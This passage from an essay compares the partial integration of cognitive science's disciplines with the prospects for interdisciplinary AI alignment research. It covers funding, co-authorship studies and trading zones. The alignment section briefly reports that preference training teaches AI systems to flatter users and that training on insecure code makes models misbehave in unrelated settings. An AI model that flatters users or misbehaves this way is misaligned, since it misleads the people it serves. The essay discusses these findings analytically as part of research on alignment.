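The consistency fallacy is still a live issue in 2026, for instance in the dispute over what Centaur's match with human brain activity proves.

### Money and people without the theory

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice thinks brain research has taken over for the wrong reasons. In *The Declining Influence of Cognitive Theorising* (2009), he counted 28 models of mental processes in the 41 papers that the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* published in 1989 and 1990. He found such models in only 3 of 27 papers in two 2008 issues of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. This evidence is weak because the two journals never had the same aims, and Shallice himself called it "very flimsy".

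Shallice found that imaging had generally supported the old theories, and that imaging researchers still needed a psychological analysis of the task before they could subtract one scan from another. He therefore looked for social causes to explain his count. Scanners are expensive, and biomedical scientists are better represented on the committees that award grants. A large team had to publish quickly in a prestigious journal to get its next grant, so its paper often reported a single experiment. A good paper in cognitive psychology reports several, each dealing with an objection to the one before.

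Shallice also blames psychologists for fighting over theories when they could have consolidated them. By 1974 they had a simple model of working memory, with a central controller and a few temporary stores. A 1999 book proposed a definition of working memory of more than a hundred words, too long to be much use to a neighbouring discipline.

In 2010 Shallice and Richard Cooper called cognitive neuroscience a "troubled marriage" between cognitive science and neuroscience, but thought it had great promise as long as its researchers didn't abandon the cognitive side. In *Epilogue to The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Neuroscience* (2013), two of the field's advocates, Ochsner and Kosslyn, call it perhaps the dominant approach to studying the human mind, but concede that most of its theories still rely on everyday words such as "memory" and "emotion". They write that no existing computational language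 describes more than "thin slices" of human information processing.

Some of those slices are good, though. Povich, a philosopher, considers model-based cognitive neuroscience the best example of the two fields working together. A researcher fits a formal model to people's choices, then looks for brain activity that tracks the model's quantities. For instance, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the gap between expected and actual reward on each trial, and researchers have found activity that tracks such gaps in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. They couldn't have looked for this activity without the theory. Two learning rules that predict different gaps could in principle pass Coltheart's test.

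### People, money, questions and theories

One field can absorb another's researchers, funding, questions or theories, and the evidence differs for each. *The “cognitive neuroscience revolution” is not a (Kuhnian) revolution* (Petrovich and Viola, 2022) uses software to assign each paper to a field by its content, and counts authors.

| Authors of at least one paper in | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
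| Cognitive science | 11,478 | 79,061 |
| Psychology | 28,293 | 397,879 |
| Neuroscience | 42,281 | 408,513 |
| Both cognitive science and neuroscience | 3,136 | 25,110 |
| Both psychology and neuroscience | 3,648 | 65,956 |

The share of authors in cognitive science who also published in neuroscience rose from 27% to 32%. About two-thirds still published no neuroscience, and the number of these authors grew nearly sevenfold. Neuroscientists were forming closer ties with psychology than with cognitive science as a whole. The share who also published in psychology almost doubled, from 9% to 16%, while the share who published in cognitive science fell from 7% to 6%.

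Petrovich and Viola also found that about 17% of the citations in experimental psychology journals go to neuroscience journals, while only about 2% of neuroscience's citations go to experimental psychology. The percentages differ because neuroscience journals contain far more references. On the totals they give, each percentage comes to roughly a million citations, so the difference doesn't show that psychology is subordinate. Over forty years, the share of neuroscience's citations that went to psychology rose, and the number of neuroscience journals citing experimental psychology tripled. They conclude that the two fields have been integrating and that no revolution in Kuhn's sense took place. But one field can absorb another without such a revolution.

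The evidence that cognitive neuroscience absorbed the project is strongest for particular questions, such as attention. Bruer followed 28 leading researchers on attention and counted how often other authors cited them together. Between 1985 and 2005, citations that paired a neuroscientist with a psychologist increased about elevenfold, compared with 2.6-fold for all pairs. By 1990 a group containing both neuroscientists and psychologists had formed, and in 1995 its strongest link was between Posner and Petersen, who had worked together on the 1988 word study. Bruer worked for the McDonnell Foundation, which had funded much of the effort to bring the two fields together, but his counts come from public citation records. Attention is a favourable case because psychologists already had detailed theories of it and neuroscientists could study it in monkeys.

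The evidence for cognitive science as a whole is weaker. In *The cognitive (r)evolution*, Carollo, Fong and colleagues (2025) mapped which works are cited together in papers on cognitive science, and concluded that the literature had become more physiological since 2000. But only one of the eight main groups on their map for this period, on mirror neurons, is plainly about the brain, and it contains 9 of the map's 481 documents. Several others concern embodied cognition and related philosophical theories. The search also covered only papers that used the phrase "cognitive science", so it would have missed researchers who now describe their work entirely as neuroscience.

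Cognitive neuroscience doesn't seem to have absorbed AI to the same extent. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, examined 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of about 3%. Since the 1990s this work has focused particularly on neurodegenerative diseases, and neuroscientists who use AI to analyse patients' scans aren't continuing Newell and Simon's project. Methods developed in one subfield have also rarely spread to others.

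The McDonnell and Pew grants were new money, and nothing suggests that they came out of cognitive science budgets. Shallice's complaint is that brain research could attract much more money, which would draw young psychologists towards it even if nobody lost a grant. Some departments also changed their names. MIT has had a Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences since 1986, and Dartmouth's psychologists now work in Psychological and Brain Sciences. Renaming a department is a small change, but it influences whom the department hires next.

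Theories have changed least. Cognitive neuroscientists still explain thought as computation over representations, and many of their experiments still begin with a task and a model that psychologists devised. They have absorbed much of the psychology of perception, attention and memory, along with many of its researchers, but linguists' theories of grammar and philosophers' arguments about meaning remain mostly outside the field.

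## Whether a shared theory or a shared problem holds a field together

Cognitive neuroscientists took over many of cognitive science's questions without including most linguists and philosophers. Whether this broke up the field depends on what had held it together. On one view, disciplines unite when a theory connects their subject matters. On another, they unite around a problem that none of them can solve alone, even if they still disagree about theory. Some historians and sociologists of science think that researchers need neither a shared theory nor a shared problem, as long as they have somewhere to meet and something to exchange.

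### Genes in the chromosomes

*Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) defines a field by its central problem, the facts that bear on that problem, its techniques, and the expectations about what a solution will look like. An interfield theory explains how the things one field studies relate to the things another studies.

In 1903 geneticists could infer from breeding plants and animals that some kind of unit, later called a gene, passed on each trait, but they couldn't find out where the genes were. Cytologists, who studied cells under the microscope, could see the chromosomes and suspected that these carried heredity, but they didn't have a way to learn how a chromosome produced any particular trait. Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently noticed that genes and chromosomes behaved alike, and proposed that the genes were in or on the chromosomes.

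The theory then led to discoveries in both fields. Cytologists had believed that the chromosomes an animal got from its mother stayed together as a set when the animal made eggs or sperm. But geneticists knew that animals could inherit different traits independently, so Sutton predicted that the mother's and father's chromosomes must be shuffled. An animal with four pairs of chromosomes could then make 2⁴ = 16 combinations instead of two. Cytologists looked again and found that he was right. Cytology led to a prediction in genetics too. There were far fewer chromosomes than genes, so some genes had to travel together, and breeding experiments turned up traits that offspring tended to inherit together.

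Thomas Hunt Morgan was the theory's main American critic until 1910. He changed his mind when his own fruit flies inherited eye colour and several other traits along with a particular chromosome.

Cytology and genetics remained separate fields. Darden and Maull think a network of such links unifies science, which is a much weaker kind of unity than Núñez and his colleagues expected of cognitive science. They also say that an interfield theory is most likely when researchers in two fields already want to explain the same phenomenon and each field has questions it can't answer alone. So on their account a shared problem usually comes before the theory, but unlike people who put the problem at the centre, they don't think it is enough.

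### Needing what the others know

Donald Norman stated the second view strongly in 1980. He wanted a cognitive science in which no part was independent of the others, "the whole requiring the parts, and the parts the whole" (quoted in *Interdisciplinarity*, Rogers, Scaife and Rizzo, 2003). In such a field, linguists and psychologists would need each other to finish the job, but they wouldn't need a single theory.

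Nowakowski points out in *Can the Interdisciplinarity of Cognitive Science Be Saved Through Deconstruction?* (2022) that interdisciplinary work often succeeds without producing a new field, as when biologists and game theorists worked on evolution. He counts Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies as a success of this kind but a failure at integration, because it mostly benefited psychology.

### Trading without agreeing

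The historian of science Galison (2010) argues in *Trading with the Enemy* that scientists from different fields often coordinate by agreeing on an exchange without agreeing on what the things exchanged mean. In the same way, two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette even if one thinks the statuette is sacred and the other thinks it is just decorative. Galison calls the area where this happens a trading zone, and thinks that scientists develop a stripped-down language for it, which may or may not grow into a full one.

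The smallest trading zone he describes consisted of one number. Around 1990 mathematicians were counting how many curves of a given degree fit in a certain geometrical space. They had 2,875 of degree one and 609,250 of degree two, and a computer program gave them 2,682,549,425 of degree three. Physicists working on string theory, using methods the mathematicians could not understand, got 317,206,375 for degree three. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and the corrected answer matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

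A trading zone can also fail to last. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build a field called neutronics, but it more or less disappeared.

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied what people exchanged at a zoology museum founded at Berkeley in 1908. The museum depended on amateur naturalists, a wealthy patron, university administrators, hired hands and its director, Joseph Grinnell. An amateur might value a stuffed bird as part of a collection, while Grinnell used such specimens to study how the environment shapes species. Star and Griesemer call something like this a boundary object, meaning that it is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

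The birds alone would not have been enough. Grinnell also issued exact instructions for collecting and labelling specimens, and the handouts from his 1913 course resemble the field manuals Berkeley students still used in the 1980s. Star and Griesemer conclude that a museum can't manage this much diversity by simple pluralism, letting everyone work as they like. Star later complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière* that people who borrowed the idea had concentrated on its flexibility and neglected the rest of it.

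Paul Thagard applied Galison's idea to cognitive science at the Society's 1998 conference. In his summary, printed in Schunn and Epstein's *Interdisciplinarity of Cognitive Science*, he describes a trading zone where psychologists and AI researchers exchange computer models, and another where psychologists and philosophers exchange accounts of how people think and how they ought to. Research on analogy used both, since its programs drew on psychological theories that go back partly to philosophers such as Mary Hesse, who wrote about analogy in science in the 1960s.

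A computer model makes a good boundary object because psychologists can treat it as a theory and engineers can treat it as a tool. Because they use it differently, the two groups can also lose interest in each other's work without disagreeing about anything.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about what happens to a field under strain.

| What holds researchers together | If the theory is challenged | If the problem is redefined | If the money moves |
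|---|---|---|---|
| A theory that connects their subjects | They separate unless a new theory connects them | Little changes if the theory still applies | They keep using the theory wherever they work |
| A problem that none can solve alone | They argue but stay | Some disciplines leave and others join | They stay if they still need one another's results |
| Shared places, tools and objects | They carry on while the tools work | They carry on if the tools suit the new problem | They stop meeting unless somebody else pays |

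Plate tectonics is good evidence that a shared theory can hold a field together. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, partly because matching fossils had turned up on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists, geophysicists and palaeontologists all had reason to care about this problem, but it mostly divided them for about half a century.

In the 1960s researchers worked out that the sea floor spreads outwards from mid-ocean ridges. As new rock cools at a ridge, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses, so the floor carries matching magnetic stripes on each side. If rock from a reversal 780,000 years ago lies 15.6 kilometres from the ridge, that side has moved about two centimetres a year. In 1965 the geophysicist Tuzo Wilson used the theory to predict that certain faults between sections of a ridge would slip in the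 opposite direction to what their layout suggested. Two years later the seismologist Lynn Sykes confirmed this from earthquake records.

A shared problem had evidently not been enough. The case also fits the prediction about money, since the US Navy paid for much of the mapping of the sea floor. But geologists who had never worked for the navy adopted the theory too. We can't learn from this case what happens when a shared theory fails, because this one succeeded.

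Climate assessment comes closer to the second view. Since 1988 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has asked physicists, ecologists, economists and others to report to governments on global warming. No theory covers both the physics of clouds and the cost of closing a coal plant. The experts have kept working together even though they have not always been able to narrow their disagreements. In 1979 an American committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the Panel's 2013 report gave the same likely range.

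Governments redefined the problem in Paris in 2015, when they agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and asked the Panel for a report on that target. Removing carbon dioxide from the air then mattered more, and so did people who knew about forests and farmland, roughly as the second view predicts.

The third view explains some of the daily work better. Energy modellers and economists write scenarios of future emissions, climate modellers use these to project temperatures, and ecologists estimate how those temperatures will affect crops or forests. An ecologist can use a scenario without accepting the economics behind it.

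The Panel is an unusual case, though, because it assesses research without employing the researchers, who keep their posts in their own disciplines, and because governments keep asking it for an answer. Cognitive science had no comparable demand for an explanation of the mind.

### Cognitive science under strain

Connectionists challenged the shared theory in the 1980s and the field did not split, which seems to count against the view that a shared theory holds it together. But the computational theory of mind may never have been an interfield theory in Darden and Maull's sense. Its closest equivalent to Sutton's prediction was the one George Miller tested in 1962, about transformations and the difficulty of sentences. Cytologists had gone back to their microscopes in response to Sutton's prediction, but when the one Miller tested didn't hold up consistently, linguists went on revising their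 grammars for reasons of their own.

Cognitive scientists therefore shared an outlook more than a theory that let one discipline correct another. Losing the common framework mattered less than one might expect because it had seldom allowed such correction. Some narrower theories have, as when the Rescorla–Wagner rule guided neuroscientists' search for learning signals in the brain.

The shared-problem view better explains what happens when the problem changes. AI researchers took part in cognitive science while studying people seemed a good way to build intelligent machines. Most left once they could make progress by raising a score on a benchmark, because they no longer needed psychologists.

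The evidence on funding is mixed. The Sloan Foundation's grants paid for seminars that flourished for only a few years, which fits the third view, but the journal and the Society outlived the grants. Cognitive neuroscientists also kept working together after their first large grants ended, by which time they had students trained in both fields. Galison's account of wartime radar suggests that an exchange can outlast a joint project when people take useful ideas back to their own field. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned from radio engineers to ignore every detail of a circuit that didn't affect the relation between its input and its output. After the war he used the same approach in quantum theory, where it helped him win a Nobel Prize.

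### Whether the disciplines needed each other

Rogers and colleagues suspect that combining disciplines is necessary less often than researchers suppose. They argue that many advances come from people who rework the ideas of their own discipline and borrow from others where it helps. They warn that combining whole frameworks can produce a mish-mash that is weaker than either. At a meeting of their European project, psychologists tried to persuade sociologists that understanding people's jobs requires knowing how cognition works. A sociologist asked why anyone would need to look inside the brain, since "It's all out there."

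One of their main examples is Edwin Hutchins, who described cognition as spread across a crew and its instruments. He reworked an existing idea, but he learned how such systems behave by observing people at work, as an anthropologist would. The example supports the claim that nobody has to invent a joint theory, but it is weaker evidence that one discipline was enough.

In another of their examples, a pressing problem brought two disciplines together. Software engineers at Lancaster University wanted to design better systems for air traffic control, and sociologists there had watched how controllers worked together. The engineers couldn't use the sociologists' long descriptions, so the team built a tool in which the sociologists could record their findings in a more structured form. Neither group had to adopt the other's theory, but both had to change how they worked.

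"The mind" is a much vaguer problem than air traffic control. Critics of the second view can reasonably object that it is too broad to hold a field together, because a problem that researchers can divide up gives them no reason to collaborate. Norman came close to conceding this in 1990. He had hoped that topics such as learning, memory, language, emotion and consciousness would force the disciplines to combine, but he acknowledged that researchers could go on studying each of them within a single discipline.

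The usual reply is that cognitive scientists can study narrow problems within the broad problem of the mind, just as doctors treat particular diseases. They can study how children learn the past tense or how a crew finds its position at sea, and some of these problems do need several disciplines. I find this a convincing defence of particular collaborations, but a weaker defence of the field as a whole, because people who work on verbs have no special reason to talk to people who work on navigation. Shared problems explain why each group works together, but the groups belong to one society because they share a conference and a journal.

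### Four things to check

Nowakowski points out that if the founding of a new discipline is the only sign of integration, then it is circular to say that integration creates new disciplines. It would help to have signs of integration that an outsider could check in any field before a new discipline is founded.

A common test of success can help hold a field together. When string theorists and mathematicians got different numbers for the same quantity, they could hardly read each other's work, but both knew that at least one number was wrong. The way a dispute between disciplines ended can show whether they shared a test. They did if the losing side accepted a result from the other discipline, but probably didn't if each side kept to its own journals. Much of cognitive science lacks a common test, since psychologists and engineers judge a model by different standards.

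Mutual dependence is harder to measure, because people can collaborate out of friendship or for a grant. During the war, radio engineers couldn't design effective radar circuits without physicists, and the physicists couldn't build the apparatus without the engineers. By contrast, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade suggested in 1981 that psychologists would study how people think and anthropologists would study what they think, a division of labour in which either group could do its half without the other. The best check is to ask which of a field's most admired results would have been impossible without one of its disciplines.

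Surveys can provide indirect evidence. Schunn and colleagues asked first authors at the 1994 conference who had played a main part in each of five stages of the research, from choosing the question to writing the paper. Second authors contributed to an average of 2.8 stages in mixed-discipline teams and 1.8 in single-discipline teams. This suggests the mixed teams shared the work, although their members were no more likely to call the result very successful.

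Joint training is the easiest condition to check, because universities publish what their staff studied. Within a few years of their dispute, the mathematicians and string theorists were discussing how to train students who could move between the two subjects. At the cognitive science conferences of 1994 and 1995, almost no authors gave cognitive science as their training. A field can do good work for decades with little joint training, but it has to keep recruiting people from other disciplines.

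Finally, whether a field holds together depends partly on what researchers would lose by no longer attending its conference or publishing in its journal. An AI researcher who stopped going to the Cognitive Science Society's conference in the 1980s could go to AAAI's instead and might well have been better off. Linguists had little to lose either. In the years that Schunn and colleagues sampled, linguists' articles in *Cognitive Science* received an average of 1.3 citations a year, compared with 3.4 for psychologists' articles, though the sample included only two articles by linguists.

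The fact that a field is hard to leave is weak evidence by itself that a shared theory or problem holds it together. The difficulty of leaving can also keep people together who don't need one another's results, as it did with the behaviourists and mental testers in American psychology.

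## Whether AI alignment is likely to integrate only in part

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value. Its researchers often say, as the founders of cognitive science did, that no single discipline can solve their problem. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The paper focuses on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which was more truthful. Debate works only if people can judge such arguments well, and the AI systems of 2019 couldn't argue well enough to test this. Irving and Askell proposed experiments, which social scientists would help design, with people as the debaters as well as the judges.

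Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, charities and AI companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and its first 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford test a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

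However, the fund's research agenda separates the disciplines. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls the work interdisciplinary but divides it into questions for each discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own, so an economist can apply without reading the section on cognitive science.

UK AISI's own research team has a more demanding plan. It wants to combine mathematical guarantees with experiments on models and people in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. For instance, a theorist might prove that honesty is the winning strategy in a debate as long as the judge is right often enough. That guarantee is worth little until someone measures how often real judges are right.

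In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's conference in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, and described it as "a call to arms". They wrote that cognitive science had so far had little influence on the most advanced AI systems, although cognitive scientists had studied the relevant questions for decades. They wanted the workshop to discuss what a system should aim at when people's values vary and change, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The speakers included Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur.

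Two of the five organisers work at AISI, and the programme set aside time to explain how to get AISI funding. Irving also co-wrote a longer statement of the case, *AI alignment is a human problem*, with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. Much of the evidence that alignment is interdisciplinary therefore comes from one institute and people connected with it, which is a reason for caution, as it was with the Sloan Foundation's list of six disciplines.

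### An argument from cognitive science

Someone who knows the history of cognitive science might reason as follows:

1. Alignment needs several disciplines.
2. Machine learning supplies most of its people, venues and standards.
3. A similar imbalance left cognitive science only partly integrated.
4. So alignment will probably integrate only in part.

The first premise has the best support, because developers train AI systems on human judgements. Typically, raters compare two answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

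P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores that the second model gives the two answers. Suppose that the answers are equally accurate but A flatters the user, and that raters choose A 73% of the time. The second model will then score A about one point higher than B, since 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. Developers train the AI system to get high scores, so it learns to flatter. Nothing in the formula separates a better answer from a bias in the raters.

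These numbers are invented, but Voudouris and colleagues point out that AI systems do often tell users what they want to hear. Psychologists have measured many biases of this kind. For example, people's choice between two options can change when an irrelevant third option appears, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. In its agenda for cognitive science, UK AISI asks researchers to map such errors and design ways of collecting judgements that reduce them. Voudouris and colleagues name four further bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise the supervisor lacks.

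The need for philosophers and anthropologists is harder to demonstrate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. They mostly rely on preferences instead, and researchers seldom consult the disciplines that study values. This is good evidence that researchers neglect those disciplines but weaker evidence that they need them, because it also shows that researchers could write influential papers without their help.

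Some researchers doubt that alignment needs much more work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. The article itself concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Even if current strategies are enough, they will still depend on people's judgements, so this doubt weakens the case for involving psychologists less than the case for involving researchers from other fields.

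The number of disciplines alignment needs also depends on what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish researchers who see intelligence as one universal capacity from those who see it as many capacities tied to particular contexts. The first group looks for a unified solution to alignment, which a fairly uniform field might find. The second expects different solutions in different settings, so a hospital's system and a bank's might need different experts. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) questions whether alignment is mainly a technical problem.

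### Who does alignment research

The second premise is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. UK AISI lists seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project. Four are professors of computer science or machine learning, and one runs Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety. The other two, Marcelo Mattar and Sydney Levine, study the mind. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's priority areas, most of which belong to mathematics or computing. The exceptions are cognitive science and economic and game theory.

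Seven advisers are a small sample, and the fund isn't typical of the field, because UK AISI chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. If even this list is mostly mathematics and computing, the rest of the field is probably less varied.

The largest relevant study concerns a different division, between AI safety, which focuses on loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics, which focuses on bias and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often researchers in the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" or "algorithmic bias", and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

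About 45% of the papers contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and just under 10% both. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by adding up the keywords in their papers, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and compared the results with those from the same network after shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

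| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between camps that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between camps that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The numbers support a milder conclusion than Roytburg and Miller's, which is that the two camps form a deeply divided field held together by a few people.

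Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of the repeat authors were mixed, which seems at odds with the 83.1%. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These two percentages are consistent with the 83.1% if, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety authors, 36 between two ethics authors and 17 between one of each. That leaves no room for a mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a camp. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't show the mixed authors as a separate group, though they are the people most likely to connect the two camps.

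The method itself also produces some of the separation. It labels authors by their papers, so writing a paper together pushes co-authors towards the same label. If two people write about reward hacking together, that paper moves both of them towards the safety camp and then counts as a collaboration within it. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

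Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper using only its own words. In this network, 71.2% of links were within a camp, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had ignored the divide. The divide is therefore real but smaller than the headline suggests.

The claim that a few people hold the field together is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the bridging connections, but the underlying result is about the best-connected 5% of authors. These authors still carried 86.4% of the chains when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so their importance comes mostly from the structure of the whole co-authorship network and has little to do with safety and ethics. Ethics researchers were also poorly connected to one another, with only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs within five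 steps, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs.

The study groups researchers by topic rather than by discipline. A computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias counts as an ethics researcher, and a philosopher who studies deception by AI systems counts as a safety researcher. About three-quarters of the papers came from general conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing. The study left out journals, preprints and company reports, so a philosopher who writes only for philosophy journals wouldn't appear in it.

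Even so, if most of these authors trained in computing, as the choice of conferences suggests, they divided over what alignment is for despite similar training. Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, while critics of ethics research say its recommendations are too vague for an engineer to carry out. A machine learning researcher can hold either view, so adding more disciplines won't necessarily settle the disagreement.

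Reis and Cava (2026) describe another split, between behavioural and representational approaches to alignment. Roughly, researchers can study what a system does or the internal states that cause its behaviour. Psychologists argued over a similar choice for decades, but alignment researchers have less reason to, since they can study both in the same system. In its plan for safety cases, AISI treats evidence about behaviour and evidence about a model's internals as complementary.

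### What imbalance did to cognitive science

The third premise partly reverses cause and effect. The disciplines had not merged in the late 1970s either, when computer scientists still wrote much of the journal *Cognitive Science*. Psychologists came to dominate partly because AI researchers left, and the imbalance then reinforced a separation that had already begun.

If that is right, the current share of machine learning researchers in alignment matters less than whether they need knowledge from the other disciplines. It also matters whether psychologists or economists who join them can build careers in alignment.

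The roles have also reversed since the 1970s, with AI researchers now running the main venues and cognitive scientists trying to publish in them. A psychologist who discovers that raters' choices depend on the order of the answers has found a fault in the training data, but may not have a model that scores higher on any benchmark. Cognitive science reviewers once rejected programs that came without human data, and AI reviewers who expect a benchmark improvement could similarly reject the psychologist's paper, although no such pattern has been documented.

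The other disciplines don't always have a finished theory to offer, either. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) describes a workshop where computer scientists and social scientists discussed what was holding back alignment for people who work alongside AI systems. The barrier they mentioned most often was too little theory of how people and AI interact. Researchers have decades of theory about human teams, but what they know about teams of people and AI is scattered across cognitive science, organisational psychology and the study of human–computer interaction.

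### Borrowing from social psychology

Engineers could still borrow some of what psychologists know about groups of people. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could.

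If AI agents behave like Darley and Latané's listeners, adding reviewers to a team that keeps missing problems would give each agent more reason to leave problems to the others. In that case, it would be better to make one agent responsible for checking. Engineers would have to test this, because AI agents may have nothing like a person's sense of obligation.

Borrowing a concept in this way requires less integration than working together. Reinforcement learning researchers took a learning rule from animal psychology and then worked mostly independently of that field. Engineers could do the same with diffusion of responsibility.

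*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines philosophy and cognitive science more closely. Contractualists in philosophy hold that an act is right if it follows rules that rational people would agree to. Working out such an agreement every time would take far too long, so Levine and colleagues add the idea from cognitive science that a good reasoner spends effort only where the extra accuracy is worth it. An AI agent that manages a queue, for instance, could normally follow the rule of first come, first served, and consider what everyone would agree to only when somebody has an emergency. The proposal needs philosophy to supply the standard and cognitive science to supply a practical way of approximating it. Whether developers can train an agent to behave this way is a separate question.

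### Where the comparison breaks down

*There is no royal road to alignment*, by a philosopher of science, argues that alignment probably seems more unusual to the people working on it than it would if compared with other episodes in the history of science. This is a fair reason to compare it with early cognitive science, but the two fields differ in ways that affect the forecast of how far alignment will integrate.

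Alignment researchers can test the systems they study far more freely than psychologists can test people. They can run the same model a thousand times, retrain it on different data and examine its internal activity. Voudouris and colleagues cite the finding that training a model on examples of insecure computer code can make it misbehave in settings unrelated to code. A philosopher and an engineer who predict the effect of some training can check their predictions with the same experiment. Cognitive science often lacked such a shared test across disciplines.

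This favours integration, though less than it might seem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on proxies such as tests of honesty. They must still judge what a good score implies about a system that nobody has built yet, and different disciplines may disagree about that. Easy testing can also hinder integration, since shared benchmarks allowed AI researchers to stop consulting psychologists.

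Urgency can also either help or hinder integration. During the Second World War, it led physicists and radio engineers to cooperate on radar. But a company that needs a safety method within months will probably ask the machine learning researchers it already employs, because a doctoral student starting to learn both machine learning and psychology will need several years. In the short run, urgency probably hinders integration, except where the problem is plainly about people.

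Funders have more influence over AI alignment than they had over cognitive science for most of its history. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. At that scale, a single new fund could change which disciplines take part. The UK fund, called the Alignment Project, has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, has also looked beyond computing, announcing eight AI safety projects that bring in sociologists, economists and specialists in Indigenous governance.

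Concentrated funding can also disappear quickly. AISI announced in early 2026 that it would take applications for a second round that summer. Its later page, *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The seminars that the Sloan Foundation funded flourished for only a few years. An economist with one alignment grant still has to satisfy other economists to be promoted.

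Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, which can avoid that problem. A company can put a philosopher and an engineer in the same team without asking whether either would get tenure. Askell, for example, was working at OpenAI when she and Irving called for social scientists. Companies can also act on a psychologist's finding by changing how they train the next model, which a university department can't do. But they don't award doctorates, and they can close a team when priorities change. They are also more interested in problems that affect their products than in whose values a system should follow. Employment in companies therefore favours joint work on particular problems more than it favours a lasting discipline.

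Together, these differences make complete separation less likely than it was for linguistics and cognitive science, but they don't make a unified field likely. The closest ties will probably form around human supervision and teams of agents, where engineers need facts about judgement and cooperation that researchers in other fields already know how to study. Philosophers and anthropologists who want to change the aims of alignment have less to offer engineers who are content with those aims.

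### Whether partial integration would be enough

Pluralists could accept this forecast but deny that it is bad news. One argument for their view is that groups with different approaches are less likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose three research groups each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. Researchers with the same training and methods are more likely to share such assumptions.

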